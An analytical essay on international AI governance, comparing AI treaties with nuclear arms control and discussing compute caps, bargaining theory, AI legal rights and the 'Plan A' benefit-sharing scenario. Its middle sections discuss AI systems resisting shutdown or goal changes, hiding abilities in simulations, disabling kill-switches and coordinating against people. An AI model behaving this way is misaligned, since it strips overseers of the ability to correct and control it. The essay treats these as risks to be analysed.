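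Chips are much less like uranium once they are in use. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but a chip carries no lasting trace of what it computed last month. Examining the finished model does not show conclusively whether a promise was kept, either. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for understanding how AI models work internally do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

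### How a fixed limit decays

The more serious difference is that AI developers keep needing less compute to get the same result. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years, or 1/216 as many.

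A cap of 10^24 operations would block the model today but allow an equally capable one after about two years and seven months. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored would need about 200 years to train the model today, but only about 11 months to train an equally capable one three years later. The table shows the effect of different rates of improvement, starting from 10^26 operations in each case.

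| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Years until it fits under 10^24 | Years until it needs no approval (10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 20-fold | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The true rate is very uncertain. Estimates from the three families of models that Ho and colleagues used range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little until a training run is large, so the fall may also be slower for small projects. That would give inspectors more time, since someone training a model on a few hidden chips would not get the full benefit of methods companies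 developed for huge data centres.

Limits based on compute are already becoming outdated. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the models Anthropic released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a threshold there could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended regulating large developers' models from 10^25 operations. At a sixfold yearly improvement, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

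A treaty could lower its cap every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise argues that monitoring has to widen over time or cover a great deal from the start. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, it would need only about 100 in less than four years at the sixfold rate. Scher and colleagues judge that a project of the first size is easy to find and one of the second size is very hard to find.

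Their answer is to ban research into training AI with less compute. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But the cap on compute, which inspectors can check fairly well, would then last only as long as the research ban, which is much harder to check. And as AI systems take over more of the research, interviews with human researchers will reveal less of it.

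Another option is to limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Better algorithms also lower the loss, so they would not weaken this limit the way they weaken a limit on compute. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not cover those later stages, in which developers teach models to solve problems and write code. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three Claude models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic prefers to test finished models and let outside evaluators see how it develops them. This requires the kind of access that rival governments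 find hardest to grant.

Uranium enrichment also became more efficient, but far more slowly. Early American plants used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity for a standard unit of enrichment work, and modern centrifuges use about 50. This nearly fiftyfold improvement took about half a century, and AI developers would match it in a little over two years at the sixfold rate. The total cost of enrichment fell by less, because electricity is only part of it. Physics fixes how much enrichment work it takes to turn natural uranium into a given amount of bomb material. Centrifuges made cheating easier to hide, because the plants are small and use little power, but governments had decades to adapt.

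Nuclear limits could stay the same for a long time. The superpowers agreed in 1974 to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, and an explosion of that size is as powerful now as it was then. An AI treaty would need someone with the authority to keep changing its thresholds. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either government could therefore let the limit become less effective by withholding approval, without breaking the treaty.

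## Who has to agree: governments, companies and AI systems

Negotiators of an AI treaty would face two complications that nuclear negotiators did not. A treaty between the United States and China would bind the two governments, but private companies build most of the leading AI systems. The systems may also have aims of their own, which could affect whether any agreement lasts.

### Presidents and chief executives

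Nine states own all the world's nuclear weapons, and very few people in each can order a launch. In the United States, as Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the president can give the order from anywhere on Earth without anyone else's consent. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Gibbons sees a similar concentration of responsibility in AI, where individuals such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei decide when to release systems that could eventually harm millions of people.

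A nuclear launch order can kill millions within half an hour, whereas any harm from releasing an AI model depends on what people do with it, and more than a billion people now use AI. Gibbons quotes two other specialists who see no nuclear counterpart to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it if users discover something dangerous, but it can't recall an open-weight model. The closest nuclear parallel is probably the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology abroad. Libya bought parts and a bomb design, but it still had to make the bomb material, and it had not built a weapon when it gave up its programme in 2003. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. An agreement on dangerous open-weight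 models therefore has to take effect before their release, when nobody yet knows everything users will get them to do.

Agreements with more parties are also more likely to be broken. If each party independently has a 98 per cent chance of keeping its word for ten years, the chance that all of them do is 96 per cent with two parties, 83 per cent with nine and 36 per cent with fifty. Non-proliferation has survived some defections, because one more small arsenal didn't destroy anyone else's deterrent. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, but the treaty continued. A ban on superintelligence might not survive a single defection if the defector lost control of its system or gained a decisive advantage from it.

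An agreement on AI would need far fewer parties than there are AI developers. Most developers of leading models depend on a few chip makers, and Chatham House, a policy institute in London, notes that they also rely on cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. If the American and Chinese governments agreed on a limit, and Taiwan and the Netherlands helped to control the supply of chips and chip-making machines, they could stop most other developers from exceeding it. The companies would have to comply with the agreement but wouldn't have to sign it. Controlling supply is less useful against models people have already downloaded, and it will become less effective as developers learn to manage with fewer chips.

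Governments would also depend on companies for much of their information. Chatham House says that regulators lack the computing power and expertise to test private models independently. It cites estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Some company leaders have called for a slower pace, but companies have commercial reasons to resist costly rules and keep their methods secret. Chatham House adds that the US government sees no need to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that the Chinese government can't accept checks that give outsiders access to its models.

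A government could reduce the number of parties that have to agree by taking over its country's leading AI projects. Gibbons notes that a 2024 report to Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. AI would then have a single chain of command in each country, as nuclear weapons do, and a government that signed a treaty could order its own laboratories to comply. But the report proposed the programme as a way to win the race to advanced AI, so such a programme might make governments less willing to sign.

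### When a deal is better than a fight

No treaty between governments would bind an AI system that had its own aims and could resist its owners. If developers couldn't correct such a system, people might have to treat it as a rival and look for terms it would prefer to conflict.

Political scientists have a standard model of when rivals can find such terms. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments ever go to war, since war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would reduce A's payoff by a and B's by b. On average, war is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Any division that gives A between p − a and p + b is better than war for both of them.

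In Fearon's example, two sides, A and B, are dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If A's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, both prefer any split that gives A between $50 and $90. The stronger side gets better terms, but unequal strength alone does not give either side a reason to fight.

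The model also helps explain why nuclear peace has required so little agreement. If each side would lose more in a war than the whole stake is worth, any division of the stake, even a very unfair one, is better for both than war. Two nuclear powers can therefore leave a dispute unsettled for decades.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational rivals might still fight. One is that they disagree about who would win, and each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength. If both sides in the $100 dispute think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will insist on at least $60, so no division can satisfy both.

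The other reason is that a side can't commit to keeping a deal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Expecting to meet many more times doesn't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate at the next meeting.

### How a shift in power breaks the deal

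A deal can also fail if one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose A and B divide $100 now and another $100 later. B is stronger today and would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. A war now would cost each side $20 and decide who gets the money in both rounds, so B would gain 0.8 × $200 − $20, or $140, on average from fighting.

If they keep the peace, A can offer B at most the whole $100 in the first round. In the second round, A will leave B only as much as B could then expect from fighting. The table shows how B's choice depends on A's later strength.

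| A's later chance of winning | B's share in the second round | Most B can get from peace | Value to B of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $60 | $160 | $140 |
| 40% | $40 | $140 | $140 |
| 60% | $20 | $120 | $140 |
| 90% | $0 | $100 | $140 |

B does better by attacking now if A's chance of winning will rise above 40 per cent. Yet even in the last row, both sides would gain from a deal that gave B $75 in each round. B would get $150 instead of $140, and A would get $50 instead of the $20 it could expect from war. A would promise this today, but B has no way to hold A to the promise once A is stronger. Fearon emphasises that B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept, not because it expects A to attack later.

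The United States was in a similar position before the Soviet Union had the bomb, but it didn't attack, even though some of its generals wanted to. It may have thought a war would be too damaging, or had moral objections that the model leaves out. A foreseeable loss of power is therefore a reason to fight, but it doesn't make war inevitable.

Governments could face the same problem over a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would start a preventive war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country over research that looked harmless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't exploit a decisive lead. It concludes that this would be very hard if rivals were confident that the United States would gain such a lead and abuse it, but more feasible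 if they were unsure.

### Why people and AI systems might fight

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have human-level abilities, can plan strategically, and have goals that conflict with people's. Goldstein thinks both of Fearon's obstacles would be unusually serious.

People and AI systems would find it hard to agree on who would win a conflict between them. Scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory, and there would be no earlier war to learn from. People who thought of AI as a docile servant might see no need to bargain. Developers have one advantage over nuclear planners because they can run copies of the system in a simulated conflict, but a system that recognised the simulation could hide its abilities.

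Power could also shift much faster between people and AI systems than it does between countries, because each new generation of AI may be far more capable than the last. Some of the most important disputes would be over things that affect future power. An AI system that accepted an off-switch would become weaker, and people who let it improve itself would become weaker relative to it. Powell (2006) finds that bargaining over such things, as with the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938, involves the same basic commitment problem as preventive war.

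Unlike B in the example, people can prevent the shift by not training the next system, which is one reason Goldstein recommends limits on the growth of AI capabilities. Holding off would be much harder while companies and governments were racing one another. Humanity isn't a single party either, and an AI system might offer one government help against another in return for more freedom.

A war between people and AI systems might also be harder to contain. Nuclear rivals have kept wars limited partly because each side could recognise boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, and expect the other to respect them. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own that people could offer to spare in exchange for the same restraint, and that their data centres may be inside human cities.

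Goldstein argues that AI systems would not need a government to organise a war, since most wars today are civil wars and many copies of one system could act together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July acted together without a government. Goldstein's remedies are less convincing than the diagnosis. They include making AI systems different enough from one another that they would struggle to cooperate, and giving them a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or a democratic state of their own. These conflict, because a state would help AI systems organise, which the first remedy is meant to prevent.

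### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein make a more modest proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that some legal rights for AI systems would make people safer, whether or not the systems are conscious. Today an AI system is its owner's property. A company will want to retrain or replace a system whose goals only partly match what the company intended, and a capable system will have a reason to resist.

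In their model, people and the AI system face another prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Salib and Goldstein reject three simpler solutions:

- Punishment would not deter a system that already expected people to shut it down.
- A right not to be deleted would cost people something without giving them anything in return, so the system would expect them to withdraw it eventually.
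- A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody to sue.

One proposal is that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as companies can. A system might then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could enforce a deal of that size. If each trade has a payoff of 3 for each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 that either could gain by attacking. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate.

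Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. This is right only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/d, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. This limit allows the value of a trade to fall by about 20 per cent a year if there is one trade a day, but by less than 1 per cent a year if there is one a month. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of trades, which would help, but the discount also has to include the risk that the other side will attack or stop trading.

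The proposal offers a way out of the gunslingers' problem, which repetition alone can't solve. Two gunslingers who ran a profitable business together would each have a reason to keep the other alive. AI systems would have a similar reason to protect people for as long as they needed them as partners. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could be a long time, even if AI became better at everything. Suppose a system could do research worth $1,000 an hour, but its data centre needed maintenance that would take it an hour. The system would gain by paying a person $200 to do the job, even if the person took ten hours.

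Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this argument has limits. If energy were scarce, for example, keeping people alive might take more energy than their work was worth to an AI system. The system might also build a cheap robot to do the maintenance. And if it could predict when it would stop needing people, trade might do little to protect them even before then. The system would have no reason to honour the last deal, so people would have no reason to keep the peace before it, and the system could foresee this too.

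Some evidence from human history suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, researchers gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, and those Israelis became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups differ much less in ability than people and a superintelligence would, and neither side could expect to replace the other with copies of itself.

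Some other proposals depend less on human labour. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi wants to let AI systems earn wages and own stocks, land and bonds. He says that Salib and Goldstein's version differs in assuming that AI will still want to employ people. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems would value a legal order because it would protect them from one another as well as from people. This could hold for a time, but a group of AI systems could also protect one another's property while ignoring ours. European settlers, for example, had property law that often did little for the people whose land they took.

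Salib and Goldstein also borrow from nuclear deterrence. They suggest a system that could cripple the world's production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AI much more than people. In Fearon's model, an AI system with a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, but which would lose the equivalent of 2 per cent of the stake by fighting, would insist on at least 88 per cent of the stake. If the threat to chip production raised its expected losses from fighting to 40 per cent, it would accept 50 per cent. But such a system could go off by mistake, as the false alarms of nuclear attack in 1979 and 1980 suggest, and a capable AI system would have a strong reason to disable it first.

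### Whether rights would speed the loss of control

Rights that let an AI system earn money could also help it become strong enough to do without people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also require the systems to report how they used their computing power. A system that owned property would at least have something to lose if it broke these rules, and Salib and Goldstein would set penalties according to how much a violation helped the system gain power.

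They conclude that rights are still more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because without rights a moderately powerful system would attack anyway. At worst, they think, rights would delay a conflict and make it more destructive. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the alternative to rights is conflict. If developers could contain such a system with monitoring and restrictions, giving it money and legal protection might create a danger they would otherwise have avoided.

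*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar stag hunt but finds that only conflict is stable once an AI system has enough to gain from seizing control. Legal rights wouldn't help at that point, and people might not know they had reached it.

Salib and Goldstein recommend granting AI systems rights early, while the systems are still weak, because a concession that people don't have to make shows that they mean to cooperate. They aren't very worried about being unable to reverse the decision, since people would probably unite to withdraw the rights if AI did something frightening. That reassurance weakens their proposal, because an AI system has less reason to rely on rights that people can easily withdraw. But if the rights are hard to withdraw, people may have given up control for good.

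The same tension affects the off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts already balance one person's rights against another's, so the law could allow people, after due process, to shut down a dangerous AI system that had rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that a recall like those for defective cars would have to respect the rights of systems that counted as persons, and also suggests balancing rights. *Against Coercion*, however, would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their trained parameters and the computing resources they need to exist, which seems hard to reconcile with an off-switch. Balancing is safer for people than inalienable ownership, but a hearing takes time, and a system that expected to lose might act before the ruling.

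### Who would be making the promise

A contract needs a party that will still exist when it has to be carried out. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an AI agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to work on a computer network, and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. It suggests answering this by looking for a coherent set of beliefs and desires, but acknowledges that these are hard to identify, partly because nobody can read them directly from a model's billions of parameters. If one copy signs a contract and disappears when its task is finished, it is unclear whether the other copies owe anything.

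*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that under current arrangements no penalty reaches an AI agent itself. The law holds a responsible person liable after the fact, but that person may be unable to supervise even one agent working at machine speed, let alone all the agents it creates.

States and companies aren't perfectly unified either, and Fearon's model simplifies by treating each state as one actor. But a state has a treasury and officials who remain responsible for its treaties after a change of government. The law could similarly register a group of AI agents as one legal entity, with money that a court could seize. This would settle who pays for a broken promise, but it wouldn't make the agents act as one.

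A deeper difficulty is that developers train an AI system's aims. No government can rewrite what its rival wants during a negotiation, but a developer might retrain a system to accept worse terms, or to want nothing that conflicts with its owner's wishes. Developers would have little need to bargain if they could do this reliably. Otherwise, they couldn't be sure that a system would keep a large promise just because it had kept many small ones. Bargaining would be most useful with systems that respond predictably to incentives but whose aims developers can't fully correct. Such systems may be realistic, since Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals.

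### The view that AI is only a tool

Many people would reject the idea of bargaining with AI. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) discusses the objection that AI systems only simulate thought, and that nothing can have legal status without consciousness. It replies that companies, trusts and states aren't conscious but have legal status because it is useful. This is a good answer to the legal objection, but it doesn't show that giving AI systems legal status would be useful.

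A stronger version of the tool view doesn't depend on consciousness. When a product causes harm, the law can make the manufacturer pay and fix the fault. If AI systems could own property and be sued, a company might blame a system with little money for damage that the company should have prevented. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of advanced AI, and Gibbons emphasizes harm by malicious users. Both positions fit this view, in which the only parties to an agreement are people and their institutions. The same is true of nuclear weapons, though AI involves many more parties.

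For now, treating AI systems as tools is the better basis for law. Developers can still switch off or retrain the systems they sell, and holding companies responsible gives them a reason to prevent harm. This approach would become less adequate if people could neither correct nor reliably contain some systems, because classifying a system as a tool wouldn't stop it from resisting. Governments could prepare by studying which promises to an AI system they could keep, without giving any system rights yet. Until they grant those rights, anything an AI system earns belongs to its owner.

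## Dividing the gains and the power

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war without settling their disagreements about property, religion and elections. They also left the division of Germany unresolved for four decades. Advanced AI might settle such disagreements by making one country so much richer and stronger than the others that it could decide how they lived.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would have risen about ninefold, since (2.5/2)^10 is about 9.3. At more familiar rates of 5 and 2 per cent, it would rise by only about a third. China's economy would be a thousand times larger after the decade of fast growth, yet its government would have good reason to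 feel less safe. Rivals who expect growth like this need to agree early on who gets what, because later one of them may no longer have to bargain.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear order did contain one bargain over gains. Under the NPT, states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections were promised peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament in return.

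Most states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to acquire them. Iraq and Libya cheated, but North Korea is the only member to have left and tested a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty isn't the only reason for members' restraint, because many didn't want a bomb or relied on American protection.

The treaty's promise of technology has a mixed record. The IAEA helps poorer members with cancer treatment, crop breeding and electricity, though only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of the most sensitive equipment, and many developing countries complain that the restrictions deny them what the treaty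 promised. In 2008 the group opened civil nuclear trade to India. India thus got a benefit meant for treaty members without giving up its weapons.

The nuclear powers have done worst on disarmament. They have cut their arsenals a great deal since the 1980s, but all five that the NPT recognises still have nuclear weapons 56 years after it took effect, and the treaty sets no deadline for giving them up. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans the weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In 1998, Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that year, called the NPT's division of the world "nuclear apartheid". American allies are more forgiving, and most of them refused to take part in negotiating the ban.

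Almost every member has stayed in the NPT anyway, probably because what they value most is that their neighbours also forgo nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would offer most countries much less of this kind of security, since their neighbours can't build a leading AI model in any case. They would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe whether or not they signed. Their main reason to sign would be a share of AI's benefits, and benefit-sharing has worked only moderately well in the nuclear bargain.

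### Clubs that compensate outsiders

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz summarises, follows the model of "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 programme of civil nuclear aid. Participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI projects, share AI's benefits widely, and jointly withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that stayed out. The leading countries would give up some freedom and some profit but keep the technology. Other countries would have both the promise of benefits and the threat of losing access to chips as reasons to join.

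*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a related arrangement called NPT+. A few powers would develop advanced AI and agree on norms for using it. Other countries would go without the underlying technology, and the powers would compensate them, perhaps by letting them use the systems over the internet. India could turn a reactor to military use because it was in India, whereas a country that only sends requests to a model abroad can't retrain it. But the provider can cut that country off at any time.

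Great powers have good reasons to like NPT+. It protects their lead, and tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than inspecting what a country does at home. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the arrangement to erode. Excluded countries will protest if the compensation is poor, companies inside the club will want to sell to them, and members may let friendly countries break the rules. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced their strict controls on exports to communist countries with a much looser arrangement. NPT+ also depends on countries being able to enjoy AI's benefits without the inputs that make it dangerous. If an ordinary economy needs the same chips that train dangerous systems, excluded countries will feel they are giving up too much.

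The larger problem is that NPT+ would leave its members free to race one another. NPT+ would be enough for safety only if the temptation to take risks faded as AI improved, just as extra warheads became less valuable once both superpowers could retaliate. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers that gave up biological weapons in 1972 already had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union cheated anyway.

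### Plan A

The most detailed proposal asks the United States and China for that unprecedented kind of limit. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A" in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. It is a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the main steps are:

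1. Both governments declare their chips, pause the training of new models, and move the chips into data centres that the other side can audit. The plan's authors think they could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips.
2. Companies publish how they train their models, but not the trained parameters.
3. Training resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts, and set those systems to work on alignment.
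4. Once people are confident that the systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give them some powers of government, including control of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

The authors prefer this to a complete halt because they expect any treaty to collapse eventually and want to make good use of the time before then. The table shows what each party would give up and receive.

| | Gives up | Receives |
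|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of its lead in chips and methods | Time for alignment research, and a rival it can audit |
| China | The option of overtaking in secret | American research methods, and a much larger share of the world's compute |
| Leading AI companies | Trade secrets and the freedom to race | Permission to keep building and selling models |
| Canada and Mongolia | The safety of not being a target | Payments, jobs and a stake in the AI economy |
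| Other countries | Unsupervised AI development | Data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth |

Plan A would put new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia so that each country's rival could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, each side would expect to lose its new data centres. The plan's name for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

In the United States, a "citizen's dividend" would replace lost wages. In the scenario, it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, and only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. These figures depend on extraordinary growth, and many economists would reject them. The plan's structure matters more here than its forecasts, because a government could pay a much smaller dividend if growth were much slower.

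Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks the chance of a total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent even if it happened, but he considers every alternative worse.

### Whether abundance makes sharing cheap

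Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, is more hopeful about the incentives. AI Prospects' *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that AI could greatly expand what countries can make, and that no country can be confident of winning a race. Sharing an enormous gain then becomes more attractive than risking everything for dominance. Drexler does not expect governments to change course today, but he wants them to prepare detailed plans for cooperation so that they can switch quickly when the danger of competing becomes obvious.

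A simple calculation supports this. Suppose two countries each have a wealth of 1 today, and AI will raise the total to W. They can split W equally, or race, in which case the winner gets all of it and the loser stays at 1. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a government, racing is better only if its chance of winning exceeds ln(W/2)/ln W. That threshold rises with W, from 50 per cent if W is 4 to 70 per cent if W is 10 and 90 per cent if W is 1,000. The calculation leaves out the risk of losing control of the technology, which would strengthen the case for sharing.

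But the result changes if governments care about power. Two countries can't both gain power relative to each other, even if both become a thousand times richer. A government that cares only about its share of power gets half from an equal split, so it prefers to race whenever its chance of winning is above 50 per cent, however large W is.

Plan A illustrates the conflict. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, gives the scenario's shares of world compute before the deal and in 2040, when total compute would be roughly 10,000 times larger. The last column is calculated from those figures.

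| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Growth in its own compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | About 4,400-fold |
| China | 8% | 20% | 25,000-fold |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% | About 37,500-fold |

Americans who focus on medicine and income will see a 4,400-fold gain, but others may focus on the US lead over China, which would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but worries that if the deal broke down, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race that followed. Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. Moscow suspected the Baruch Plan of locking in an American lead, whereas Plan A would give the lead away, so Washington may be the harder government to persuade.

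The scenario is also designed to preserve the balance of power, at the expense of some abundance. It caps each country's growth at one doubling a year, so that neither can outgrow the other, and confines the fastest growth to monitored zones. Drexler argues that security, unlike dominance, can grow for everyone. If countries used AI to build defences on a huge scale, and could verify that these were only defences, each could be safe without being stronger than its rival. This would remove one major reason for wanting power, though it wouldn't satisfy a leader who wanted power for its own sake.

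### Promises about a surplus that doesn't exist yet

Most of the benefits in these proposals would arrive years after the parties had begun to show restraint. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for two nuclear power reactors, which an American-led consortium was to build by a target date of 2003. Builders had only begun pouring concrete in 2002 when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The deal collapsed, and the consortium never finished the reactors. Each side could fairly say that the other had broken its word.

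A promise to share AI's gains would be harder to enforce because of the commitment problem in Fearon's model. Plan A proposes to address this by giving each side something of the other's that it can destroy. The United States would place its data centres within China's reach and use chips that stopped working unless China kept sending them an encrypted signal. China would do the same for the United States.

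Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own, and both countries would fall back on the chips they had stored since before the deal. China would go from having a little over half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. The punishment would also have to extend to chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, because otherwise the cheater could rebuild quickly. Nuclear retaliation is also terrible for the country that carries it out, but a government whose cities are already burning has much less to lose than one that has only detected suspicious training runs.

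Sharing the gains would also make a failure of the deal more dangerous. Davidson reads the plan's estimates as implying that the extra compute could make an uncontrolled burst of AI research about 25 times faster in 2033 than it would have been without the deal, and about 600 times faster in 2040.

The plan gives little detail on how the parties would settle smaller disputes. A forum critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, cites a scene where a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until China gives in. The critique argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without agreed procedures, such as those of the World Trade Organization. One of the plan's authors replied that the group deliberately kept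 the structure loose, and that transparency with improvised bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

That reply is reasonable, and formal procedures can fail too. The WTO lost its ability to decide appeals in 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. But while bargaining by strength might preserve a rough balance between Washington and Beijing, it offers nothing to a small country whose share of the wealth fails to arrive. Such countries would do better to insist on assets they could hold early, such as data centres they controlled, than on a percentage of income in 2040.

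### Countries outside a two-power settlement

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that countries relying on American or Chinese AI could remain formally sovereign but lose practical control over their industry, defence and politics. China's premier, Li Qiang, appealed to the same fear in 2025 when he said AI could become "an exclusive game for a few countries and companies", as The Express Tribune's *The race to rule AI* reports.

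Benefit-sharing may not remove that fear. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and Manning find that calls for it are motivated by inclusive growth, technological self-determination for poorer countries, and the sharer's geopolitical aims. Cheap access to an American model serves inclusive growth and the sharer's aims, but it may work against self-determination by making a country more dependent.

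In Plan A, other countries would be what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He says including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, but would be a nice gesture. The main difference from the NPT is that the nuclear powers had to offer other countries something in the 1960s, because dozens of them might otherwise have built bombs. Most countries can't make a comparable threat over AI, so the superpowers have less reason to offer them good terms, or to honour the terms later.

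Taiwan and the Netherlands have leverage because they are essential to the chip supply, and Canada has some because it could refuse to host Chinese data centres. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes one reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting the data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because America could easily seize them. Mowshowitz thinks the money could persuade voters.

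Middle-sized economies could also build their own models. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that they could train competitive models within a few years by pooling their computing centres and researchers, though keeping up would take much more investment. Having their own models would give them a stronger claim to a vote but complicate any deal. Davidson asks where Europe's data centres would go under Plan A. If they were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to punish European cheating.

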